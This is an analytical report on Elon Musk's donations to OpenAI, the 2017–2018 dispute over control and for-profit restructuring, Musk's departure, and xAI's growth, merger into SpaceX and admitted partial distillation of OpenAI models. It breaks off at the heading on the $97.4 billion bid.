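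The dates of Musk's gifts matter more than the exact total. About two-thirds of the money had arrived by May 2017. After that he paid only rent, which he kept paying for eighteen months after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. The Verge's *After I received these reassurances* (2026) quotes his testimony that he gave more than $10 million after his co-founders reassured him about the nonprofit. The judge's order says he gave just under $10 million after he left the board in February 2018.

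### The written evidence on terms

Neither side produced a signed agreement attaching conditions to Musk's gifts, so the terms have to be pieced together from OpenAI's founding documents and the founders' emails.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, defined its purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. It also committed OpenAI to benefiting the public and ruled out organising it for anyone's private gain. The commitment to openness was much weaker, because OpenAI would only "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and was free to decide when that was. In April 2020, five months before Musk stopped paying its rent, OpenAI amended the certificate to replace the promise to open-source the technology with a promise to "distribute" it.

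OpenAI was more definite with the tax authorities. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes OpenAI's application for tax exemption, which said it planned no role in developing commercial products, intended to make its research freely available, and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies. These statements support Musk's understanding of what he was paying for, but they described OpenAI's plans to the government and were not promises to him. The application disclosed no agreement between him and OpenAI.

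The emails weaken Musk's position on openness. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", which is difficult to reconcile with a condition that OpenAI always publish its work.

His case on the nonprofit form is stronger, although his own messages are inconsistent. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". But on September 20, 2017, during talks over OpenAI's future structure, he told his co-founders to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool" providing free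 funding for a start-up. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

That email is the closest thing to a written condition, and Musk sent it after the last of his $5 million payments. It could explain why he kept paying rent, but it isn't evidence of what he and OpenAI had agreed about the earlier $25 million.

At least one informed outsider understood the donations much as Musk did. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's large donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott hadn't seen any terms and was guessing at the donors' views. But he had no reason to take Musk's side, and his reaction suggests that Musk didn't invent this understanding for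 the lawsuit.

### Two readings of the same gifts

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) summarizes Musk's allegation that Altman and Brockman knew his contributions were "contingent upon using his money charitably". He later named two terms: that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Michigan Public (2026) quotes his lawyer as saying at trial that OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity".

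OpenAI replied that these were "general-purpose donations". Every gift to a charity supports the aims in its founding documents, so a donor who wants to restrict a gift further must say so. OpenAI pointed to the tax rules, under which a donor's restriction must be "more specific than broad limits" already in the charity's articles. Its accounts reported no restricted donations, and OpenAI said that Musk could have read them and that he never objected. But OpenAI prepared those accounts, so they are better evidence of how it classified the gifts than of what its founders had told Musk.

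OpenAI also relied on Musk's use of intermediaries, Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, whose agreements with him described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable". The court had to consider whether he could nevertheless sue and whether the gifts created a charitable trust. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found a "genuine dispute of material fact" about whether Musk had attached his two terms to the gifts, and left it for trial. The jury then decided the case on timing and did not resolve that dispute.

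The documents indicate that Musk gave to what everyone involved called a nonprofit working for the public, and that his co-founders encouraged him to think it would stay one. They never promised him full openness, and no one wrote down what "remain a nonprofit" ruled out. It might have meant that OpenAI could never own a profit-making company, or only that a nonprofit had to stay in charge of any such company. OpenAI has kept a nonprofit in formal control throughout, so it can claim to satisfy the second, weaker meaning.

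### What a restricted grant would have looked like

In an ordinary restricted grant, the donor and charity agree on a purpose, how to tell whether the charity has kept to it, and what happens to the money if it hasn't. In a California case that both sides cited, for example, a foundation paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. Under the contract, the gift would move to the university's San Francisco campus, or to another medical school in the state, if Los Angeles broke the terms. The foundation sued, claiming the university had appointed someone unqualified, and in 2005 an appeal court allowed the foundation to enforce its conditions.

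Musk had seen stricter terms in FLI's longer grants, which came with yearly reviews. Of his gifts to OpenAI, the four Teslas had the clearest terms, which nobody has had to reconstruct from old emails. He named the four employees who were to have the cars, and those employees received them.

One clause could have done the same for the cash. For example, OpenAI might have agreed to spend Musk's gifts only while it had no profit-making subsidiary, to give an equal sum to another AI charity if it created such a subsidiary, and to let him sue if it refused. There would have been little to argue about in March 2019, because OpenAI would have needed his consent for the capped-profit company or owed another charity up to $38 million. Musk would also have known exactly when his deadline for suing began to run. A similar clause on openness would have been harder to write, because it would have had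 to define which research OpenAI could keep secret, and the founders would have had to face their disagreement about that before they took his money.

Musk would have needed OpenAI's signature, since giving through the funds wouldn't have bound it to his conditions. He could probably have got it in late 2015, because the project depended on him more than on any other donor. The clause would also have limited what he could win. It would have protected the value of his gifts, whereas at trial he sought as much as $134 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

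Without such a clause, Musk had a seat on the board and could stop paying. In August 2017 Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, told him he had withheld the next $5 million and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk said yes.

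## The dispute over control and Musk's departure

### Why donations could not pay for the computers

In the spring of 2017, while Musk was making his last quarterly payments, OpenAI's leaders were concluding that they needed far more money than donors would give. Their researchers were training a system to play the competitive video game Dota 2, and it used much more computing power than they had expected. On June 12, Sutskever explained to Musk that extra computers had once mainly let a laboratory run more experiments at a time, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of chips, and Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He said a laboratory now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive.

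Sutskever estimated the cost of computing hardware in an email of July 12, which OpenAI published in December 2024. He wrote that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. Faster computers therefore made more discoveries possible. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and he estimated that one of Google's AI laboratories had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. He believed that less than $10 billion in hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a very broad range of tasks.

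Donations could have paid for the 5,000 chips, but not for OpenAI's later costs. All the gifts it received in its first five years came to a little over 1% of $10 billion. Investors could provide far more, but only to a company that could sell them shares. Shares would also help with hiring. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay.

Sutskever's estimate of $10 billion was, if anything, too low, since Microsoft alone had agreed to invest $13 billion by January 2023. But it was a guess, and in the same email he also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

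Musk accepted the reasoning. According to Brockman's summary of a July 13 meeting, Musk said that the nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk sent his co-founders an article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018, making hardware as well as doing research. On August 11, OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

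### Equity, board seats and the chief executive

The founders negotiated for about six weeks, often through Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who had advised OpenAI since 2016 and went on to work for Musk. She testified that Musk and the others were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes" (quoted in Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*).

On August 28 Zilis sent Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to settle, which appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They asked whether he required absolute control. They could accept his being in charge for the first two or three years, but wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would control any AGI they built. They were also willing to give him more control if he spent more time on the company. Zilis thought near-full control for five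 to ten hours a week might satisfy them. Musk answered seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

The talks went on anyway, and in messages between Zilis and Brockman on September 4, one of them wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, but it is attributed to Brockman in the email archive. The difference matters a little because Brockman is a defendant and Zilis was close to Musk. OpenAI also claims that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. But according to Local News Matters, Brockman said on his first day of testimony that he and Sutskever had themselves proposed that Musk hold a bare majority and each of them 11%.

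Musk set out his plan for the board on September 13. He would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, who in practice would be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members and probably 16. With 16 members, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes. According to Bloomberg, he told jurors at trial that his majority of the shares was also meant to shrink as new investors came in.

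Musk may well have meant what he said about giving up control, but his plan for the board did not require him to give it up. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two members could therefore block an appointment, and Musk would have chosen four. He could have kept his majority for as long as he liked by having his appointees reject candidates.

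Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman taking the job but later insisted that people "needed to know he was in charge", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). A September 2017 email supports Brockman on this point, because in it Sutskever reminded Musk that he had given the same reason.

Other testimony about the talks depends on one side's word. Brockman described a meeting in August 2017 at which Musk stood up and stormed around the table after being refused the terms he wanted. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he told the jury, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Altman testified that when he raised succession, Musk said that maybe he should pass control to his children. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI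 Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls Musk adding that he hadn't "thought about it a ton". The exchange helps explain why his co-founders wanted more than Musk's assurance that he would give up control.

Musk was confident enough of a deal that he had Jared Birchall register a public benefit corporation on September 15. Its name was Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., modelled on SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation.

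### The objections of September 20

Five days later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that, but his conduct in the negotiation suggested to them that he did. He had also argued that they could leave if they disagreed with him. Sutskever replied that once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, so their resignations would no longer restrain Musk. Musk had helped found OpenAI to prevent Demis Hassabis of DeepMind from creating an "AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

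Sutskever had doubts about Altman as well. He and Brockman didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, whose reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of making money within two or three years distract them from the question of control.

Musk replied nine minutes later with his demand that they leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. In a second message he added that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", because he had withdrawn that offer.

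In court Musk described the email as the "final straw". He said that his co-founders had gone back on what they had agreed, and that they really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as many shares as possible. Sutskever's email supports the first complaint, since he and Brockman did change their minds at the last moment. But it contradicts the second, because they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep Musk.

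Brockman's private journal gives Musk's second complaint more support. He wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". At trial he said that a billion dollars would have made the work worthwhile. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, pointed out that Brockman's stake was now worth close to $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, which he had not. Brockman seems to have cared about both money and control, but the objection to giving Musk control of AGI is a good one even if Brockman also wanted money.

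### The halt to funding

The two sides also disagree about why Musk stopped paying. Brockman testified that Musk did it to pressure the others, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Piedmont Exedra dates the halt to 2018, which is too late, since Birchall was already withholding money in August 2017.

The timing fits Brockman's account somewhat better. Musk withheld the money in the middle of the negotiations, weeks before the email that he called the final straw. OpenAI needed the money, and says that Reid Hoffman had to step in to cover salaries and running costs. But a donor might reasonably hesitate to give another $5 million to a charity whose founders were discussing how to divide the shares of its successor. Musk could have had both motives, and the others could have felt threatened even if he never made an explicit threat.

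### What the founders told Musk that autumn

On September 22 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't go off and do something else. Altman was also happy to keep the nonprofit, but he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and was taking ten days away to think.

Brockman and Sutskever thought a nonprofit could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman mentioned that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, but nobody had committed the money.

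Musk set his conditions for the nonprofit in early October. According to OpenAI, he wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement that they wouldn't recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. The two men never accepted. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Zilis confirmed this under cross-examination and conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or never to set up a for-profit subsidiary.

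Brockman's journal entry for November 6 is the most damaging evidence against him. He and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", their name for a public benefit corporation. Brockman wrote that they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that the "true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

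OpenAI argues Musk's lawyers quoted these lines out of context. In the full notes, Brockman and Sutskever ranked a public benefit corporation first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something of their own third. They met Musk and told him they would try to raise money for the nonprofit. He doubted they could but encouraged them to try. OpenAI also says the two men's preference for a company "was not a secret".

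The fuller notes make a planned theft less likely, since Brockman was warning himself against one, but they don't clear him of misleading Musk. He predicted that if they went ahead, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He and Sutskever told Musk about the fundraising plan, which was real, but apparently said much less about what they would rather do.

### The proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla

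According to OpenAI, a few weeks after the October conditions Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, which he said would give it a budget of a billion dollars immediately and exponentially more later. He called it a happy accident that the for-profit company had come to nothing, saying it could never have raised enough money. Sutskever had already objected in September to running part of OpenAI's work through Tesla, arguing that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest return it could get and that OpenAI had a different purpose. OpenAI also says its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

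In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to this in mid-January, even though it would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. On January 21 Altman reported that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it. By January 31 Musk had turned against the idea, which he thought would make OpenAI lose its credibility.

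In the same email he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of only two remedies, which were to greatly expand OpenAI or Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both. He said that unless something changed, he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly.

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla the previous June, made the detailed case for Tesla when he wrote to Musk late on January 31. He said DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting its computers. He argued that OpenAI couldn't match that, and that by publishing its research it might be helping Google "for free". If OpenAI became a company on its own, it would have to build a product, which would distract it from research and might take too long. He thought the most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers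 would help Tesla build a self-driving system in two or three years, Tesla would sell many more cars, and the revenue would pay for AI research on Google's scale.

Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever before dawn on February 1, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers attributes the "cash cow" phrase to Musk and places it among the discussions of 2017, but Karpathy wrote it later and Musk endorsed it. The argument also relied on Tesla solving self-driving by about 2021, a weakness that is easier to see now.

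### Why Musk left

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on February 20, 2018. OpenAI announced that day that he would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. It said his departure would remove a potential future conflict of interest as Tesla became more focused on AI. Gonzalez Rogers dates the resignation to February 20, while OpenAI's court motion dates it to February 21. But on March 25 Zilis reminded Musk that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line email to complete his resignation.

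The conflict already existed. Eight months earlier, Musk had hired Karpathy from OpenAI while serving as its co-chair and owing it a director's loyalty. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers produced an email in which Musk told a Neuralink executive that he had no problem with pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff. They also questioned Zilis about other emails in which he considered hiring several of them for Tesla. Musk answered that it's "a free world" and people should be able to work where they want. That is a fair defence of Karpathy's right to change jobs, but it doesn't justify a director recruiting from his own charity. By late March, Zilis and Karpathy were drafting an announcement that would present Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab".

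But Musk had had this conflict since at least June 2017, so it can't explain why he left in February. OpenAI usually says he left because he didn't get full control, but he stayed for five months after his co-founders refused him control in September. By February, they had also rejected the Tesla option and the coin offering had collapsed, leaving no plan that he believed in. At the farewell meeting, he told the staff that they should pursue their own path to raising billions of dollars a year, and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, the only company he thought could get that much money.

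A year later, in a tweet of February 2019, Musk said that Tesla had been competing with OpenAI for some of the same people, that he had disagreed with some of what the OpenAI team wanted to do, and that he had problems to solve at Tesla and SpaceX. The announcement was therefore true but left out most of what had happened. His conflict of interest became impossible to manage because he now meant to build at Tesla what OpenAI would not build under him. If the others had given him control in September, he would probably have put up with the conflict.

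### The capped-profit company

Musk still paid OpenAI's rent, and Zilis kept sending him reports on its plans. She testified that she asked him whether to stay "close and friendly" with the other founders to keep information flowing or start distancing herself, and that he chose the first option.

On March 25, 2018, she reported a new idea of Altman's, that four or five large companies might invest in return for a profit capped at 50 times what they put in. In April she said that the investment would go into an unusual kind of subsidiary, and that Altman wanted to explain it to Musk personally. Altman sent Musk a term sheet on August 31, but Musk didn't reply. That December, Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

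OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, on March 11, 2019. The cap for its first investors was twice the multiple that Zilis had mentioned. The nonprofit would receive any profit left after investors and employees had reached their caps. According to OpenAI's testimony in the case, those caps added up to more than $250 billion, so the nonprofit would have received nothing from this leftover share until investors and employees had been paid that much.

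The nonprofit also transferred all its employees and "substantially all" the intellectual property it had developed to the company. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, for which it could receive up to $20 billion. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier and got a one-year exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year.

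Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days in advance. Musk's only recorded response was to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". At trial, OpenAI's lawyers showed that Musk had considered investing in it but decided not to, calling himself "supportive in spirit". OpenAI says it offered him shares several times. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him either how high the caps were or that the nonprofit had handed over nearly all its assets. Musk therefore knew that the company existed and roughly how it worked, but he may not have known how few assets the nonprofit had left.

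### Zilis's seat on the board

Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020. (Gonzalez Rogers calls her a board member when describing the events of 2017, but she was only an adviser then.) She and Altman had discussed a seat in 2018, when she advised against it because of possible conflicts of interest. Altman was willing to have her join and step down if a conflict arose. OpenAI therefore appointed her knowing that she worked for Musk.

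The board did not know that Musk was the father of Shivon Zilis's twins, born in 2021. She and Musk had agreed to keep this confidential, and she told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, after a news outlet informed her that it was about to publish the story. The board then considered the matter and allowed her to stay.

Directors of a nonprofit owe it loyalty, and the usual way to handle a competing tie is to disclose it, so that the other directors can decide whether the person should sit out a vote or leave. Zilis's colleagues could not make that decision until July 2022. Musk was no longer a donor by then, but he ran a company that was developing AI and had tried to take over OpenAI, so his interests were relevant to much of what the board discussed. The board later decided to keep her, which suggests that it might have done the same in 2021, but that doesn't excuse her for not asking.

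No evidence at trial established that the tie influenced her votes. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was on the board. In early 2023 she voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk now cites as central to OpenAI's breach of trust. That vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that she was there to represent his interests. OpenAI's leaders also credit her with helping them handle Musk when he "lashed out".

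She left the board in March 2023, the month Musk incorporated xAI. She had told a friend that there was "nothing to be done" once he started a competitor that would recruit from OpenAI.

### Musk's view of a for-profit OpenAI

OpenAI's lawyers used the events of 2017 to argue that Musk was suing over something he had once wanted. He answered that he had never opposed for-profit AI companies in general, only turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". In his court filings he maintained that any new entity had to support the nonprofit's mission. By analogy, a museum can own a gift shop if the profits go to the museum and the trustees don't become the owners of the shop and the paintings.

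Musk's own proposals don't fit this distinction well, though the distinction is sensible. His filings quote him as wanting OpenAI to remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". In the longer notes of that September 2017 call, which OpenAI published, he asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a benefit corporation or an ordinary company that would be philanthropic in spirit. He said the nonprofit should "still exist in some form". Sutskever suggested making the new entity answerable to the mission, and Musk agreed. In the surviving emails about shares and board seats, nobody set aside either for the nonprofit, and Musk would have held the majority of both at the start. Joining Tesla would have gone further, since Tesla's shareholders would have owned the work.

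OpenAI's 2019 company met Musk's test better than either of his proposals in one respect, because the nonprofit's board controlled it. But the nonprofit had given up its staff and nearly all its technology, and would be the last to receive any profits.

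## xAI as OpenAI's competitor

### Why Musk started another laboratory

When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he told its staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. On March 9, 2023, he incorporated a separate AI company, xAI, in Nevada, with himself as the only director and Jared Birchall as secretary. In an open letter published less than two weeks later, FLI and signatories including Musk asked laboratories to pause training more powerful models.

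Musk gave his reasons that April in a television interview with Tucker Carlson. He complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, which he saw as training it to lie. He wanted to build an AI that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of the universe. He also wanted to offer a third option alongside Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership.

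SpaceX, which now owns xAI, still describes Grok in these terms. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, defines truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". This is a weak argument about safety, because being interested in something does not prevent harming it. Biologists find mice interesting and sometimes harm them in experiments. In Bostrom's terms, curiosity is one more goal that a machine could pursue without sharing human values.

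Musk's argument about competition is better, and he had also made it in 2015, when he wanted a counterweight to Google. But that time he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, whereas xAI was a company he controlled. xAI was also only partly open. It published the weights of Grok-1 (the numbers that make up the trained model) in March 2024, about two weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, but kept Grok 4, its best model at the time, closed.

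xAI began as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, from Nevada state records, that it had given up this status by May 9, 2024. Musk's first suit against OpenAI was then before a California state court, and he filed his federal suit three months later. The change probably made little difference to how xAI operated, since Musk had controlled it from the start. It does make it harder for him to argue that AI companies should be held to a public purpose. OpenAI's business took on the legal form in October 2025 that Musk's had dropped the year before.

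### Investors and computers

Musk had learned at OpenAI that donations could not pay for frontier research, and he never tried to rely on them at xAI. In May 2024 xAI raised $6 billion from investors, about 45 times what OpenAI received in donations between 2016 and 2020. xAI's valuation then rose about tenfold in less than two years.

| Date | Transaction | Value put on xAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Investors put in $6 billion | $24 billion |
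| December 2024 | Investors put in another $6 billion | about $50 billion |
| March 2025 | xAI buys X, formerly Twitter | $80 billion, plus $33 billion for X |
| January 2026 | Investors put in $20 billion | about $230 billion |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | $250 billion |

xAI spent most of the money on computers. In 2017, when OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, Sutskever envied one of Google's laboratories for its 100,000. xAI's first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, opened in 2024 with about 100,000 much faster processors. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), xAI brought Colossus into service in 122 days and its successor, Colossus II, in 91. Together the two sites drew about 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

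Fast construction is the most convincing advantage SpaceX claims for xAI. The company expects leadership in AI to depend on chips, buildings and electricity. It wants to avoid the limits of the electricity grid by putting data centres in orbit, starting as early as 2028, and has asked American regulators for permission to launch a million satellites for this purpose (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Nobody has yet run a commercial data centre in orbit, and SpaceX calls the engineering "incredibly difficult".

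### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk controlled the companies on both sides of xAI's two mergers. SpaceX's filing dates the merger with X to March 28, 2025, and the merger with SpaceX to February 2, 2026, and classes both as transactions "between entities under common control". The prices are therefore weaker evidence of what the companies were worth than prices agreed between independent parties would be. A month before the SpaceX deal, outside investors had put $20 billion into xAI at a valuation of roughly $230 billion. SpaceX's valuation of $250 billion therefore had some basis, but no rival bidder tested it.

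Each merger also had a business reason. X supplies Grok with about 350 million posts a day and a way to reach users. SpaceX brought profits from Starlink, its satellite internet service, which earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025. xAI needed that money because SpaceX's AI division, which combines xAI and X, lost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue that year.

Musk founded xAI with eleven researchers and engineers, many of whom have left. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's IPO filing did not mention the "exodus" of co-founders after the February deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The omission matters because buyers of SpaceX's shares were paying partly for xAI's ability to do research, and research depends more on the people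 doing it than building rockets does.

SpaceX listed its shares on June 12 and raised $75 billion at $135 a share. The shares closed that day at $161, which made the company worth $2.1 trillion. In September, Asianet Newsable put the price at around $148. xAI no longer has shareholders of its own, so anyone who wants a stake in Grok has to buy shares in SpaceX, including its rocket and satellite businesses.

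Outside shareholders get very little say in SpaceX. Musk owns most of a special class of shares with ten votes each, and he can elect most of the directors as long as he holds a majority of that class. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1% before the listing. SpaceX expected it to fall to about 82.4% after selling $75 billion of shares to the public.

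In 2017, Musk promised that his initial control of OpenAI would not last. He later chose a structure at SpaceX in which new investors barely dilute his control, though this doesn't prove what he would have done at OpenAI.

Musk may soon combine xAI with Tesla too, as he had wanted to do with OpenAI. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the two companies have appointed five directors to lead the committees negotiating an all-share merger. On December 3, 2026, The News International's *Tesla and SpaceX reportedly prepare for merger announcement ahead of Christmas* described the companies as hurrying to settle terms before December 25, though they had not announced a deal. They already share projects, including Terafab, a planned chip factory, and Macrohard, software meant to do the office work of an entire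 company.

### Landlord to its rivals

SpaceX's AI division changed from a heavy loss-maker into its largest source of revenue within six months of the first quarter.

| Period | AI revenue | Operating result | Capital spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | loss of $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $0.8 billion | loss of $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $7.6 billion | profit | $16.4 billion |

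Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reported that the revenue came mostly from renting computing capacity to other AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, rather than from Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, a rate that would account for about half of the division's third-quarter revenue. The Albanian site Mesazhi's *xAI riemërtohet në SpaceXAI me një logo të re* put Google's payments at $920 million a month. The division's revenue also includes advertising and subscriptions on X, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a programming tool, added to it, so the total is a poor guide to what Grok earns.

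*SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026), an analysis by the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, called SpaceX an AI infrastructure business "with a space business attached". SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). SpaceX expects to have about 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and to add 10 more in 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that each gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion, so the 2027 plan alone would cost at least $300 billion. The firm thinks SpaceX will have to raise more cash within six months.

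These contracts make it harder to see xAI as a third option. Musk helped found OpenAI so that Google would not dominate AI, and his company now rents computers to Google. The rent may eventually pay for better versions of Grok, but for now xAI's data centres are helping two of its strongest competitors, which also compete with OpenAI.

### Grok against other models

Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT or Gemini. SpaceX reported about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features at the end of March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier. In February, OpenAI said more than 900 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google reported 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app. The companies count users differently, and Grok's figure includes people who came across it in X, so the gap in deliberate use may be wider.

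Model quality is harder to compare. In its filing, SpaceX claims that Grok reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers reported. The claim is about how quickly xAI caught up by 2025. It is less informative about 2026, when the leading models from several companies all scored above 90% and the test could no longer distinguish them well.

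In March 2026, a month after SpaceX had paid $250 billion for xAI, Musk wrote that the company had not been built right the first time. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru's *ИИ-компания Маска xAI переименована в SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that he admitted that month that Grok worked badly and needed rebuilding from scratch, but his post was about the company rather than the model. In October Sriram still described Grok as "overshadowed" by the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

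xAI did go from nothing to a competitive model in about two years, which few companies have managed. It had the money and the computers to do it. It also had some help from OpenAI's models.

### What Musk admitted about distillation

On April 30, 2026, in the trial of his suit against OpenAI, Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. In distillation, a developer sends an existing AI model many questions, records the answers, and trains a new model to give similar ones. This is much cheaper than producing good answers from scratch, because the existing model's owner has already paid for the research and for the people who rated its responses. The new model can pick up the existing model's skills, style and mistakes without its developer seeing the existing model's code or weights.

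Musk defended the practice as something AI companies generally do to one another. His claim has some support. In January 2025, OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, and developers everywhere compare their systems with those of competitors. But OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, and breaking a contract is hard to defend on the grounds that others do it too. OpenAI used the admission to attack Musk's credibility, but it isn't known to have sued xAI over it.

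"Partly" could cover anything from a few test questions to a substantial share of Grok's training data. xAI had given a more innocent explanation after Grok refused a user's request in December 2023 on the ground that it would violate OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had picked some of them up by accident. That may well have been true of that incident, but "distilled" normally describes something done on purpose.

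The testimony affects how much credit xAI deserves for its speed. In its filing, SpaceX attributes Grok's rapid progress to owning its data centres, its computing power and its "relentless focus on truth seeking". Learning from OpenAI's models would have helped too, but outsiders can't tell whether it saved xAI weeks or a year without knowing how much xAI used them.

### The $97.4 billion bid

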